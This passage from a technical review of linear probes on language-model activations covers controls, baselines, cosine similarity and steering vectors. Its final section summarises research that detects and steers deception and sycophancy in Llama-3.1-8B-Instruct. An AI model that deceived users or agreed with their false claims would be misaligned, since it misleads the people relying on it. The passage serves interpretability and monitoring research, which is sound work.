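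More recent work designs the random labels to test for the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from a model's activations at different positions. Success rates vary by position, so a probe could score well using only information about an activation's position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, separately in each cross-validation fold. This preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relation between activation and label. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes.

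### Baselines from surface features

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the target property. This claim is too strong, because random labels break the link between the property and everything that correlates with it. A probe that detects only a correlated feature can therefore do well on the real labels and fail on the random ones. A separate classifier that uses only the correlated features can show how well they predict the real labels.

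*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a baseline for probes that predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. One instruction came from the developer's system prompt and the other from the user. For example, the system prompt might require JSON and the user might require plain text. The prompts covered 41 pairs of instructions in several styles of wording. The baseline received only the instruction pair, the style of each instruction, and which one was in the system prompt.

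On Llama-3.1-8B, random labels gave a balanced accuracy of 0.494 to 0.498 and the baseline gave 0.80. The best probe, a version of linear discriminant analysis, reached 0.97. The appropriate comparison is with the baseline rather than 0.5, so the probe's advantage is 17 percentage points instead of 47. The estimator also matters, since a logistic probe reached 0.92 but the mean difference reached only 0.81, barely above the baseline. The best probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b beat their baselines by 20 and 16 points.

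The random-label result also shows why probes must be tested on held-out examples. Cross-validation on 5,000 examples leaves 4,000 for training in each fold, fewer than the 4,097 parameters of a probe on this model. A hyperplane could therefore fit any labels on those 4,000 examples perfectly, but probes trained on random labels have an accuracy near 0.5 on the 1,000 held-out examples.

A stronger baseline might narrow the 17-point gap. The current one adds separate contributions from the instruction pair and from which instruction is in the system prompt. It can't represent a preference for JSON over plain text regardless of who asks for it, because that would require a feature for each combination of pair and order. The probes may also combine cues specific to each kind of conflict instead of detecting one general signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of instruction averaged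 0.68 on that category but 0.50, or chance, on the others.

For letters, comparable surface features include a token's length, capitalisation, leading space and grammatical category. The grammar-only classifier described earlier is a baseline of this kind.

### Stability of the weight vector

To interpret w, a researcher needs a direction that is reproducible as well as accurate. The usual check, which Said and colleagues used, is to compare directions fitted on different parts of the data.

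Comparing the weight vectors from cross-validation is convenient but misleading, because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their examples. If w is the sum of randomly chosen positives, as in the earlier calculation, two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 even though the labels reflect no property of the tokens. Vectors fitted on two halves of the data with no tokens in common would have a similarity close to zero.

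Splitting the data into separate halves also shows how class size limits precision. GPT-J's tokens are about 1 unit from their centroid. Suppose the mean of a letter's class is δ units from the mean of the other tokens and the class has k tokens. If the tokens vary about equally in every direction, the mean differences from two halves have a cosine similarity of approximately

δ² / (δ² + 2/k).

With δ = 0.2, this is 0.99 for the 4,266 tokens that begin with S but 0.67 for a class of 100. A rare letter's direction can therefore be noisy even if the embeddings encode that letter as strongly as a common one. As with the random-label test, variants of a word should stay in the same half, because splitting them between halves would make the two directions look more alike than they should.

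In the instruction study, different estimators gave very different directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found average absolute cosine similarities of 0.02 between the mean difference and the discriminant direction, 0.07 between the mean difference and the logistic direction, and 0.30 between the discriminant and logistic directions. A hyperplane has only one normal direction, apart from its sign, so the three probes define different hyperplanes, rather than "three geometrically distinct normals to the same separating hyperplane", as the paper describes them. These hyperplanes classify many examples the same way. Some of the disagreement between the directions may be sampling noise, because 5,000 examples are very few for estimating a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions.

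## Measuring alignment with cosine similarity

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths. Researchers use it to measure how closely an embedding's direction matches a probe's weight vector w, and to compare the weight vectors of two probes. A probe's score also depends on the bias and the lengths of w and the embedding, so an embedding can have a high cosine similarity with w and still get a negative score.

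### When cosine and score agree

If θ is the angle between w and x, then w · x = |w| |x| cos θ, and the score w · x + b is positive when

cos θ > −b / (|w| |x|).

The cosine that an embedding needs therefore depends on its length. With w = (3, 4) and b = −10, it is 2/|x|:

| Point | Length | Cosine with w | Cosine needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.41 | −3 |
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
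| (−2, 4) | 4.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| (4, 2) | 4.47 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 10 |

No cosine can exceed 1, so this probe rejects (1, 1) and every other embedding shorter than 2 units, whatever its direction.

If all the embeddings have the same length, the cosine and the score rank them in the same order, because the score is then the cosine times a positive constant, plus the bias b. If b is zero, the cosine and the score always have the same sign, but they can still rank embeddings of different lengths in different orders.

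GPT-J's token embeddings come close to the equal-length condition, with lengths from 1.74 to 2.24, so the longest is 29% longer than the shortest. If two tokens both have positive cosines with a probe, the one with the higher cosine also has the higher score whenever its cosine is at least 1.3 times the other's. For the illustrative S probe, which has a weight vector of length 121 and a bias of −2.3, the cosine needed for a yes varies only from 0.0085 for the longest embeddings to 0.0109 for the shortest.

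Whether a vector's length should count depends on what the length encodes. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) discusses this for measures of social stereotypes in word vectors. It cites Ethayarajh and colleagues, who argue that length holds important information, which favours the dot product. Schröder and colleagues reply that cosine is valid where length can be neglected, and that it gives every word equal weight in an average over a group.

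### Predicting the first letter

Watkins and Bloom predicted each token's first letter by choosing the first-letter probe with the highest cosine similarity to its embedding, and got the right letter for 46,275 of the 46,893 tokens, or 98.7%. They also prompted GPT-J with two completed examples, that "heaven" begins with H and "same" with S, followed by an unfinished sentence about the token. The model completed the sentence with the right letter for 96.7% of a sample of more than 20,000 tokens.

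A sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. But the probes were trained on the correct labels for the tokens they classified, whereas GPT-J was given two examples. Watkins and Bloom write that the similar accuracies add to the suspicion that GPT-J uses the probe directions. This is weak evidence, because any two methods that are nearly always right have similar accuracies. Watkins and Bloom also report that the probes and GPT-J mostly failed on different tokens.

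Ranking all the tokens by their cosine with a single letter's probe is more informative. When Watkins and Bloom did this for S, the first 2,132 tokens all began with S, which is about half of the 4,266 S tokens. Memorisation can't explain such a long run, because if the embeddings were random vectors and the class a random set of 4,266, the run would end after only a few tokens.

Most tokens have a positive cosine with only one of the 26 probes, whereas about 13 would be positive if the directions were random. Among the remaining probes, those for the token's later letters often ranked high by cosine, which suggests that a first-letter probe also responds to its letter elsewhere in the word.

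A small cosine can decide the classification, although the post calls the cosine values generally negligible. For example, if a token embedding of length 2 has a cosine of 0.05 with a weight vector of length 121, their dot product is 2 × 121 × 0.05 = 12.1. Adding a bias of −2.3 gives a score of 9.8, which corresponds to a probability of yes above 0.9999.

Choosing the letter by dot product or by full score can give a different answer. The token's own length is the same in all 26 comparisons, so it never affects the choice, but the lengths of the weight vectors and the biases do. Suppose a token of length 2 has a cosine of 0.030 with an X probe of length 87 and 0.024 with an S probe of length 121, and that the biases are −6 and −2.3:

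| Rule | Value for X | Value for S | Letter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.030 | 0.024 | X |
| Dot product | 5.2 | 5.8 | S |
| Full score | −0.8 | 3.5 | S |

The full score is the best guide if each probe's score estimates the log-odds well, because it accounts for how few tokens begin with X. Watkins and Bloom report an accuracy only for the cosine rule. For most tokens, only one of the 26 cosines was positive, so the dot product would have given the same letter, since it has the same sign as the cosine.

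The cosine rule probably also keeps some of the information about letter frequency, because training on a rare class tends to lower both the bias and w · μ, the weight vector's dot product with the centroid. Centring the embeddings before taking cosines would remove that information.

### What cosines to expect by chance

In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, because the squares of a unit vector's coordinates add up to 1 and so average 1/d each. In GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

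The largest of many cosines is much larger than a typical one. Among 46,893 independent random vectors, the largest cosine with a given direction would be about 0.07, or about 4.2 standard deviations above zero. Among 26 random directions, the largest cosine with a given token would be about 0.03.

The figure of 0.07 applies to centred embeddings. GPT-J's raw embeddings don't quite fit this calculation, because they share a component along the centroid. A random direction's cosine with the centroid shifts the cosines of all the tokens up or down together, typically by about 0.013. The tokens' cosines have a standard deviation of only 0.008 around that common value, so the highest would be roughly 0.03 above it.

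A fitted probe needs a stricter baseline than a random direction. The sum of k random unit vectors has a length of about √k and an average dot product of 1 with each vector in the sum, so its average cosine with them is about 1/√k. For a class of 4,266 tokens, this is 0.015. For a class of 100, it is 0.10, which is higher than the largest cosine expected between a random direction and any token in the vocabulary. The tokens of a rare letter could therefore have a high cosine with their probe even if the embeddings encoded nothing about that letter.

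The same baseline helps interpret cosines between probes. In the study of conflicting instructions, the mean-difference and discriminant directions on Llama-3.1-8B had an average absolute cosine of 0.02. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average 0.012, so the two directions were barely more aligned than chance. The rhetorical-question study reduced its activations to 64 dimensions, where the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/8. Its cosines of 0.2 to 0.4 between directions from different datasets are therefore only 1.6 to 3.2 standard deviations from zero.

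If the vectors are long, a shift can have a large effect even when the cosine is small by this standard, as the 51-unit shift in the study of model updates did.

### Shared components and outlier coordinates

A set of vectors is anisotropic if its vectors point in some directions more than others. GPT-J's token embeddings are strongly anisotropic because of their distance from the origin. As calculated earlier from the published distances, the cosine similarity between two random tokens averages about 0.74 before centring. After centring, the average is close to zero.

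The shared component also shrinks the cosines between tokens and probes. If w is perpendicular to the centroid, only an embedding's offset from the centroid contributes to w · x. That offset has length about 1, but the cosine formula divides by the embedding's full length, which is about 2. Centring would roughly double the cosine without changing the dot product.

A drawback of centring is that it makes the embeddings' lengths very unequal. A centred embedding's length is its distance from the centroid, which varies by a factor of 21 in GPT-J, so cosine and score can rank centred embeddings quite differently. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.0625 from the centroid. If its centred embedding had a cosine of 0.3 with w, it would be only 0.019 units from the centroid along w. An ordinary token 1 unit from the centroid with a cosine of 0.05 would be 0.05 units along w and get the higher score,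 despite its lower cosine.

An outlier dimension, a single coordinate with unusually large values, can also dominate cosines. Suppose 4,095 coordinates of each embedding are +1 or −1 at random, and the remaining one is always 64. For two unrelated embeddings, the ordinary coordinates contribute about zero to the dot product and the outlier contributes 64² = 4,096. Each squared length is 4,095 + 4,096 = 8,191, so the cosine is about 0.5.

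Centring removes this outlier because it has the same value for every token. If the coordinate were 64 for half the tokens and −64 for the rest, centring would have no effect, and unrelated tokens would have cosines of about 0.5 or −0.5. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would fix that.

An outlier coordinate can also affect the cosine without affecting the score. If a probe gives the coordinate a weight of zero, changing the coordinate from 64 to 0 leaves the score the same but raises the cosine by 41%, because the embedding becomes shorter.

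Weaker anisotropy raises the chance baseline. For centred vectors with covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of the cosine between two unrelated vectors is approximately

√(tr Σ²) / tr Σ,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Equal variance in every direction gives 1/√d. If 100 of 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates vary ten times as much as the others, the result is 0.07, the same as for about 200 evenly spread dimensions.

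A dominant direction can also distort the directions researchers fit to activations, as message length did in AfroLlama. Two fitted directions may therefore have a high cosine similarity only because the same strong feature influenced both.

### Comparing two weight vectors

Comparing weight vectors is useful when they correspond to neighbouring values of one quantity. Sarfati and colleagues compared the nine weight vectors of their probe for the mean of a number sequence, which correspond to means of 300, 350 and so on up to 700. The cosine between two weight vectors changed smoothly with the gap between their means. They could also approximate the vector for 350 by interpolating between trained vectors, without retraining. Weight vectors for unrelated classes such as cats, dogs and horses probably wouldn't show this pattern.

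When a probe that separates one pair of neighbouring means was tested on other pairs, its accuracy fell as the pairs got farther apart, at a rate that matched the fall in cosine similarity. So the weight vectors turn gradually as the mean increases, and no single direction works well over the whole range.

The individual cosines in such a comparison depend on a choice that doesn't affect the classifier. A probe with several classes usually passes its scores through a softmax, which divides each eˢ by the sum over all the classes. Adding the same vector c to every weight vector adds c · x to every score, and this cancels in the division. The probabilities stay the same, but the cosines don't:

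| Vector added to both | Weight vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 |

Sarfati and colleagues note that this shared shift doesn't affect differences between weight vectors. An L2 penalty removes the ambiguity, because it is smallest when the weight vectors add up to zero. It also changes the baseline cosine, because C vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(C − 1), or −0.125 for nine classes. The smooth pattern across means is therefore better evidence than the value of any one cosine. GPT-J's 26 first-letter probes don't have the shift ambiguity, since each is a separate yes-or-no classifier.

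In *CUBIC*, Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025) avoid both the shared shift and the centroid by comparing differences. They looked for misleading cues in image classifiers built on models that embed images and text in the same space. For a classifier with weight vectors w₀ and w₁, they measured the cosine between w₁ − w₀ and the change in a text embedding when they added a concept to the description, for example when "person" became "person, blond". A positive cosine means that adding the concept moves the embedding towards class 1. Subtracting one text embedding from the other cancels whatever the two descriptions share. But the cosine ignores the size of the change, so a concept with a high cosine could still have little effect on the classifier's score.

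Rescaling the coordinates can also change the cosine between two probes. The weight vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are orthogonal. If the coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the equivalent weights for standardised data are (6, 2) and (8, −1.5), which have a cosine of 0.87. Each new probe gives every embedding the same score as the original probe, once its bias is adjusted for the subtracted mean.

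The correlation between the two probes' scores over a set of embeddings avoids this problem. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, it equals

w₁ · Σw₂ / √((w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂)).

If the two coordinates in the example are uncorrelated, the correlation between the probes' scores is 0.87 in either version. The scores mostly rise and fall together, even though the raw vectors are orthogonal. The correlation depends on which embeddings are in the sample, so a researcher should compute it on the tokens or texts of interest.

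### Embeddings with an arbitrary scale

Training sometimes leaves the scale of each coordinate undetermined. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies this in a simple recommender system, which predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (3, 1). The predictions are 4 and 2, and the items have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the items' first coordinates by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 changes the item vectors to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user vector to (1, 1). The predictions stay the same, but the items now have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

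The penalty determines whether training fixes the scale. Steck and colleagues show that a penalty on the product of the user and item matrices permits any such rescaling. In a special case, one of these rescalings gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Separate penalties on the two matrices allow only rotations, which preserve cosines. Even then, the resulting cosines may not be the best measure of similarity in meaning.

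"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" (Steck et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Different permitted scalings of the same trained model gave very different patterns of cosines between items, although none of the scalings was extreme. Steck et al. attribute the problem to the freedom to rescale the embeddings rather than to cosine itself. They suggest training with cosine similarity from the start, or normalising the data before or during training. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but did not test any.

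*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result and argues that keeping the embeddings at length 1 throughout training fixes the problem. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, so cosine and distance give the same nearest neighbours. Normalising only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the angles.

This is sound advice for training new embeddings, but the proof that it removes all the freedom has a gap. The proof assumes that a rescaling can't preserve the length of every item vector unless the items leave some coordinates unused. The items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are a counterexample. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.34 and the second by 0.45 gives (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32), which still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. With many items in varied directions, no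 such rescaling exists, so the conclusion should usually hold in practice. Bouhsine also claims that stretching both item vectors preserves their inner product, but it rises from 0 to 8 in the recommender example.

A linear probe takes the dot product of its weights with an embedding, just as some recommender systems take the dot product of a user vector with an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every embedding by a positive constant and dividing the matching probe weight by the same constant preserves every score but can change every cosine similarity.

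### The causal inner product

Language models have a similar freedom at their output. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) write the probability that the next word is y as proportional to e raised to λ · γ(y), where λ is the model's final activation and γ(y) is the word's row in the output matrix. Replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β, where A is any invertible matrix and β any vector, and multiplying λ by the transpose of A⁻¹ changes every dot product by the same amount. That amount cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same.

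Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it can't determine the angles between them. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product, a generalised dot product, based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, as the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both. An inner product is causal if it makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal.

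To estimate it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of any separable one. This leads to the inner product

⟨a, c⟩ = a · Cov(γ)⁻¹c,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Using it is equivalent to transforming the output vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products.

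For example, suppose two concepts vary independently across the vocabulary with variance 1, one along (1, 0) and the other along (1, 1). The ordinary cosine between these directions is 0.71. The covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and its inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. Multiplying (1, 1) by the inverse gives (0, 1), whose dot product with (1, 0) is zero, so the two concept directions are orthogonal under the causal inner product.

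Other formulas are possible because, in d dimensions, orthogonality leaves d free parameters. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them beyond simplicity. The assumption could fail if separable concepts are correlated in the vocabulary.

The inverse covariance is appropriate for differences between word vectors, but a probe's weight vectors need the covariance matrix itself, as in the formula for the correlation between scores. This is because when a matrix A transforms the embeddings, the weights must be multiplied by the transpose of A⁻¹ to keep the scores the same.

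*All or None* (Marconato, Weichwald and colleagues, 2024) proves that if two models give identical next-word probabilities, their vectors need to match only up to an invertible linear map, and only in the part of the space that affects the dot products. Any component outside that part can change cosines without changing the predictions. The paper also shows that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same probabilities or in none. One such property is that a hyperplane separates texts for which the model would answer yes to a question from those for which it would answer no. A probe's ability to separate two classes can therefore be more robust than the angle of its weight vector.

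These results concern output vectors and final activations. GPT-J's input embeddings can be changed in fewer ways without affecting the model's output. Each layer first normalises its input vector by subtracting the mean of the coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. Stretching one coordinate of the embeddings would change that divisor by a different amount for each token, so adjusting the later weights couldn't exactly undo the effect. The cosines between input embeddings are therefore not arbitrary in the way Park and colleagues describe, although this doesn't make them a good measure of similarity in spelling or meaning.

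*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends using quantities that stay the same under any invertible linear map. These include a probe's scores, if its weights are transformed along with the embeddings, and the correlation between two probes' scores. Cosines are still useful for comparing vectors within a fixed coordinate system, provided the researcher reports whether the embeddings were centred or standardised and what cosine would be expected by chance.

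## When the weight vector is not the direction in which the feature is stored

Training a probe finds a weight vector that separates two classes. Researchers often treat this vector as the direction in which the model stores the feature, for example when they add it to activations to change the model's output. The angle between the two directions can be large, because a vector that reads one feature accurately must also be insensitive to the other features in the same embedding.

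### Reading and writing two overlapping features

Suppose a model stores two features along a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6). If f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of the features in a token, its embedding is

x = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call a₁ and a₂ representation vectors. They distinguish these from what we can call reading vectors, the vectors whose dot products with x recover f₁ and f₂.

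The vector that represents a feature can be a poor choice for reading that feature's value. If f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1, the embedding is (2.8, 0.6), and its dot product with a₁ is 2.8 instead of 2. The extra 0.8 comes from the second feature, since a₁ · a₂ = 0.8. Logistic regression tilts its weight vector to reduce this interference.

To read f₁ without interference from f₂, a vector w₁ must satisfy w₁ · a₁ = 1 and w₁ · a₂ = 0. The only solution is w₁ = (1, −4/3). The corresponding conditions for f₂ give w₂ = (0, 5/3). For the embedding above, w₁ · x = 2.8 − 0.8 = 2 and w₂ · x = 1, which are the correct values of f₁ and f₂.

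The length of w₁ is 5/3, so its cosine similarity with a₁ is only 1/(5/3) = 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. Perfect reading requires w₁ to be perpendicular to a₂, but the two representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to each other, and neither do the two reading vectors. Here the cosine is 0.8 between the representation vectors and −0.8 between the reading vectors.

Editing an embedding along w₁ changes f₂ as well as f₁. Adding a₁ raises f₁ by 1 and leaves f₂ unchanged. Adding 0.36w₁ = (0.36, −0.48) also raises f₁ by 1, but it lowers f₂ by 0.8, because (0.36, −0.48) = a₁ − 0.8a₂. If the features were "begins with S" and "is capitalised", an edit along the S probe's weight vector would also make the token look less capitalised. The edit along w₁ has length 0.6, compared with 1 for a₁, and is the shortest edit that raises the probe's score by 1. It is shorter than a₁ because subtracting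 0.8a₂ reduces the edit's length without changing the score.

### From the weights back to the stored direction

Haufe and colleagues described this problem for linear models in neuroimaging in 2014. As *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports, their argument was that a classifier's weights also cancel noise, so the weight vector doesn't generally point along the difference between the classes. The remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which gives the probe's activation pattern:

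pattern = Cov(x) w.

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. A coordinate that only cancels noise can have a large weight, but its covariance with the score is zero. In the two-feature example, if f₁ and f₂ vary independently with variance 1, then

Cov(x) = [[1.64, 0.48], [0.48, 0.36]],

and multiplying it by w₁ = (1, −4/3) gives (1, 0), which is a₁.

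For linear discriminant analysis, the pattern always points along the mean difference. Write Δ for μ₊ − μ₋, so that w = Σ⁻¹Δ. The covariance of all the embeddings combines the spread within the classes and the gap between them:

Cov(x) = Σ + π₊π₋ΔΔᵀ,

where ΔΔᵀ is the matrix of products of the coordinates of Δ. Multiplying by w gives

Cov(x) w = Δ + π₊π₋(Δ · w)Δ = (1 + π₊π₋ Δ · w)Δ,

which is a positive multiple of Δ. The proof doesn't assume normal distributions. For the discriminant direction (1, −0.8) from the earlier example, the pattern points along (1, 0), the mean difference.

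The correction suits vectors that already compensate for correlated noise, but it can introduce an error when applied to the mean difference. With the same two classes in equal numbers and w = (1, 0), the pattern is (1.25, 0.8), which is 33 degrees away from the mean difference. A heavily penalised logistic probe has nearly the same direction as the mean difference, so its pattern would have nearly the same error.

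When features are correlated, the pattern for one includes part of the other's direction. If f₁ and f₂ have a correlation of 0.5, the pattern for w₁ becomes a₁ + 0.5a₂ = (1.4, 0.3), which is 12 degrees away from a₁. The mean difference mixes features in the same way. Since most adverbs contain a "y", the mean difference for that letter in GPT-J probably includes part of whatever distinguishes adverbs from other words.

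### The gap in 150 trained probes

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the gap in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning on 25 tasks. They then copied individual activations from the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. An activation counted as positive if the second run then gave the correct answer. They trained logistic probes to predict this label for every task at three layers of each model, 150 probes in all, and compared three vectors for each probe:

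| Median cosine similarity | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weight vector and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weight vectors from different training folds | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Patterns from different training folds | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The angle between the weight vector and the pattern was therefore typically more than 70 degrees, although the probes worked fairly well, with average AUROCs of about 0.84 and 0.80. The mean difference was as stable across folds as the pattern, as measured by the least similar pair among five versions of each probe.

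The cosine between the weight vector and the mean difference can be as low as 0.2 even when the noise is uncorrelated. Suppose the mean difference is (10, 1) and the coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 within each class. The discriminant weights are (10/100, 1/1) = (0.1, 1), and their cosine with the mean difference is 0.20. In standardised coordinates, both vectors become (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained on standardised activations, partly to keep a few high-variance dimensions from dominating, but compared the vectors in raw coordinates. Some of the gap they found between the vectors could come from those dimensions.

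The pattern can be stable even when the weights are not, because multiplying w by the covariance matrix shrinks its components in directions where the activations hardly vary, and those components are usually the least reliable. The training sets also overlapped, so weight vectors fitted on separate questions would probably have a cosine below 0.82.

For a two-class probe, the cosine of 0.99 means that computing the pattern adds little if the mean difference is available. The pattern is more useful when a researcher has a trained probe but not the labels it was trained on, because Cov(x) can be estimated from unlabelled embeddings.

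### How far apart reading and representation vectors can be

The gap can be much larger than in the two-dimensional example. Consider two features in four dimensions, with representation vectors

a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0),

and reading vectors

w₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3) and w₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3).

Each reading vector reads its own feature perfectly, because w₁ · a₁ = w₂ · a₂ = 1 and w₁ · a₂ = w₂ · a₁ = 0. But every vector has length √10, so the cosine between a₁ and w₁ is only 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. The two representation vectors have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and so do the two reading vectors.

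This is a small case of a construction by Garg and colleagues. They start with one unit vector eᵢ for each feature and two further unit vectors p and q, all nearly at right angles to one another, and set

aᵢ = eᵢ + hp and wᵢ = eᵢ + hq.

Apart from small errors, a feature's weight vector and representation vector have a cosine of 1/(1 + h²), and different features' representation vectors have a cosine of h²/(1 + h²). Raising h brings the first cosine towards 0 and the second towards 1. The paper's Proposition 9 shows that this works even with far more features than dimensions. If at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read every feature to a fixed accuracy.

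The proposition proves that such arrangements exist, not that training produces them. Part of the construction is unlikely in a trained probe. In the four-dimensional example, no embedding has any component along the fourth axis, so the 3 in that position of w₁ has no effect on any score, and an L2 penalty would remove it. The shortest vector that reads the first feature perfectly is (0.53, −0.47, 0.16, 0), which has a cosine of 0.44 with a₁. With many features of this kind, the cosine would be about 0.32. Reading and representation vectors would still differ greatly, but less than in the construction.

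The large cosine between representation vectors could also matter less than it seems to. Each active feature adds the same 3 units along the third axis. If the feature strengths always had the same total, their combined contribution along that axis would be constant and centring would remove it.

Proposition 11 in the same paper limits the gap by limiting the lengths of the vectors. Accurate reading requires wᵢ · aᵢ to be close to 1, and dividing by the lengths gives a cosine of about 1/(|aᵢ| |wᵢ|). If neither length exceeds γ and the reading error is below ε, the cosine is at least

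(1 − ε)/γ².

As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, each feature's two vectors become parallel and the vectors of different features become orthogonal, though more slowly. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.05, a feature's two vectors have a cosine of at least 0.95, but the proposition still allows a cosine of up to about 0.36 between the representation vectors of two different features.

Training a language model doesn't keep these lengths at 1, so the proposition gives no reason to expect alignment in practice. The lengths also depend on the unit in which f measures the feature. Doubling the unit doubles aᵢ and halves wᵢ, which leaves their product and their cosine the same. A logistic probe's score is in log-odds, so the length of 121 for GPT-J's first-letter probes can't be used in the bound without first dividing w by the amount that the feature adds to the score.

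Both propositions assume that an activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Under that assumption, they help interpret sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a small number of active features. A sparse autoencoder's encoder weights read each feature, and its decoder weights write it back. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been unsure which set of weights gives a feature's true direction. They answer that a feature has both a reading vector and a representation vector, and that the two can differ.

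### Detection and steering in one model

If the weight vector is better for reading a feature and the mean difference is closer to the stored direction, logistic regression should be better for detecting a behaviour and the mean difference better for steering. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tests detection and steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It studies deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy, which in its data means agreeing with a user's false claim.

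The mean difference and a logistic probe were each fitted in two versions, one using only the last relevant token and the other averaging over all relevant tokens. A fifth probe combined logistic regression with attention pooling, which uses learned weights for the tokens. Detection was measured on data that differed from the training data.

For steering, they used the three directions that drew on all the tokens. They added each direction at five consecutive layers while the model processed a transcript without the behaviour, then asked the model whether the behaviour was present. They measured the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The steering effect is the change in this quantity under steering, divided by its difference between transcripts with and without the behaviour. A value of 1 means steering changed the model's answer as much as the real behaviour would.

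The table gives results for the three steered directions, with steering effects at twice the shift that separates the class means:

| Behaviour and test data | Measure | Mean difference | Logistic, averaged | Logistic, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, role-play | AUROC | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| | Steering effect | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes, real conversations | AUROC | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
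| | Steering effect | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | AUROC | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.861 |
| | Steering effect | 0.40 | Under 0.07 | 0.77 |

The expected pattern holds for deception and high-stakes awareness, where the averaged logistic probe was the best detector of the five and the mean difference was the best steering vector. For sycophancy, the best detector was the last-token mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the best steering vector came from logistic regression with attention pooling. Bajwa and Poesio describe this as a reversal of the pattern.

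Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the data partly explain this result. The sycophantic and honest replies follow the same template and usually differ only in the last word, as in "I think 18 − 12 = 5" and "I think 18 − 12 = 6". Averaging over the reply dilutes the one informative token, but attention pooling can give it more weight. The mean difference at the last token might have steered even better, but they didn't test it.

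Comparing the estimators with the same pooling supports this explanation. When the probes averaged over tokens, logistic regression had the higher AUROC and the smaller steering effect for all three behaviours, so sycophancy is not an exception. When they used only the last token, the mean difference detected all three at least as well as logistic regression: 0.696 against 0.571 for deception over both test sets, 0.687 against 0.686 for high stakes, and 0.879 against 0.847 for sycophancy. How the probe combines tokens therefore matters at least as much as the estimator.

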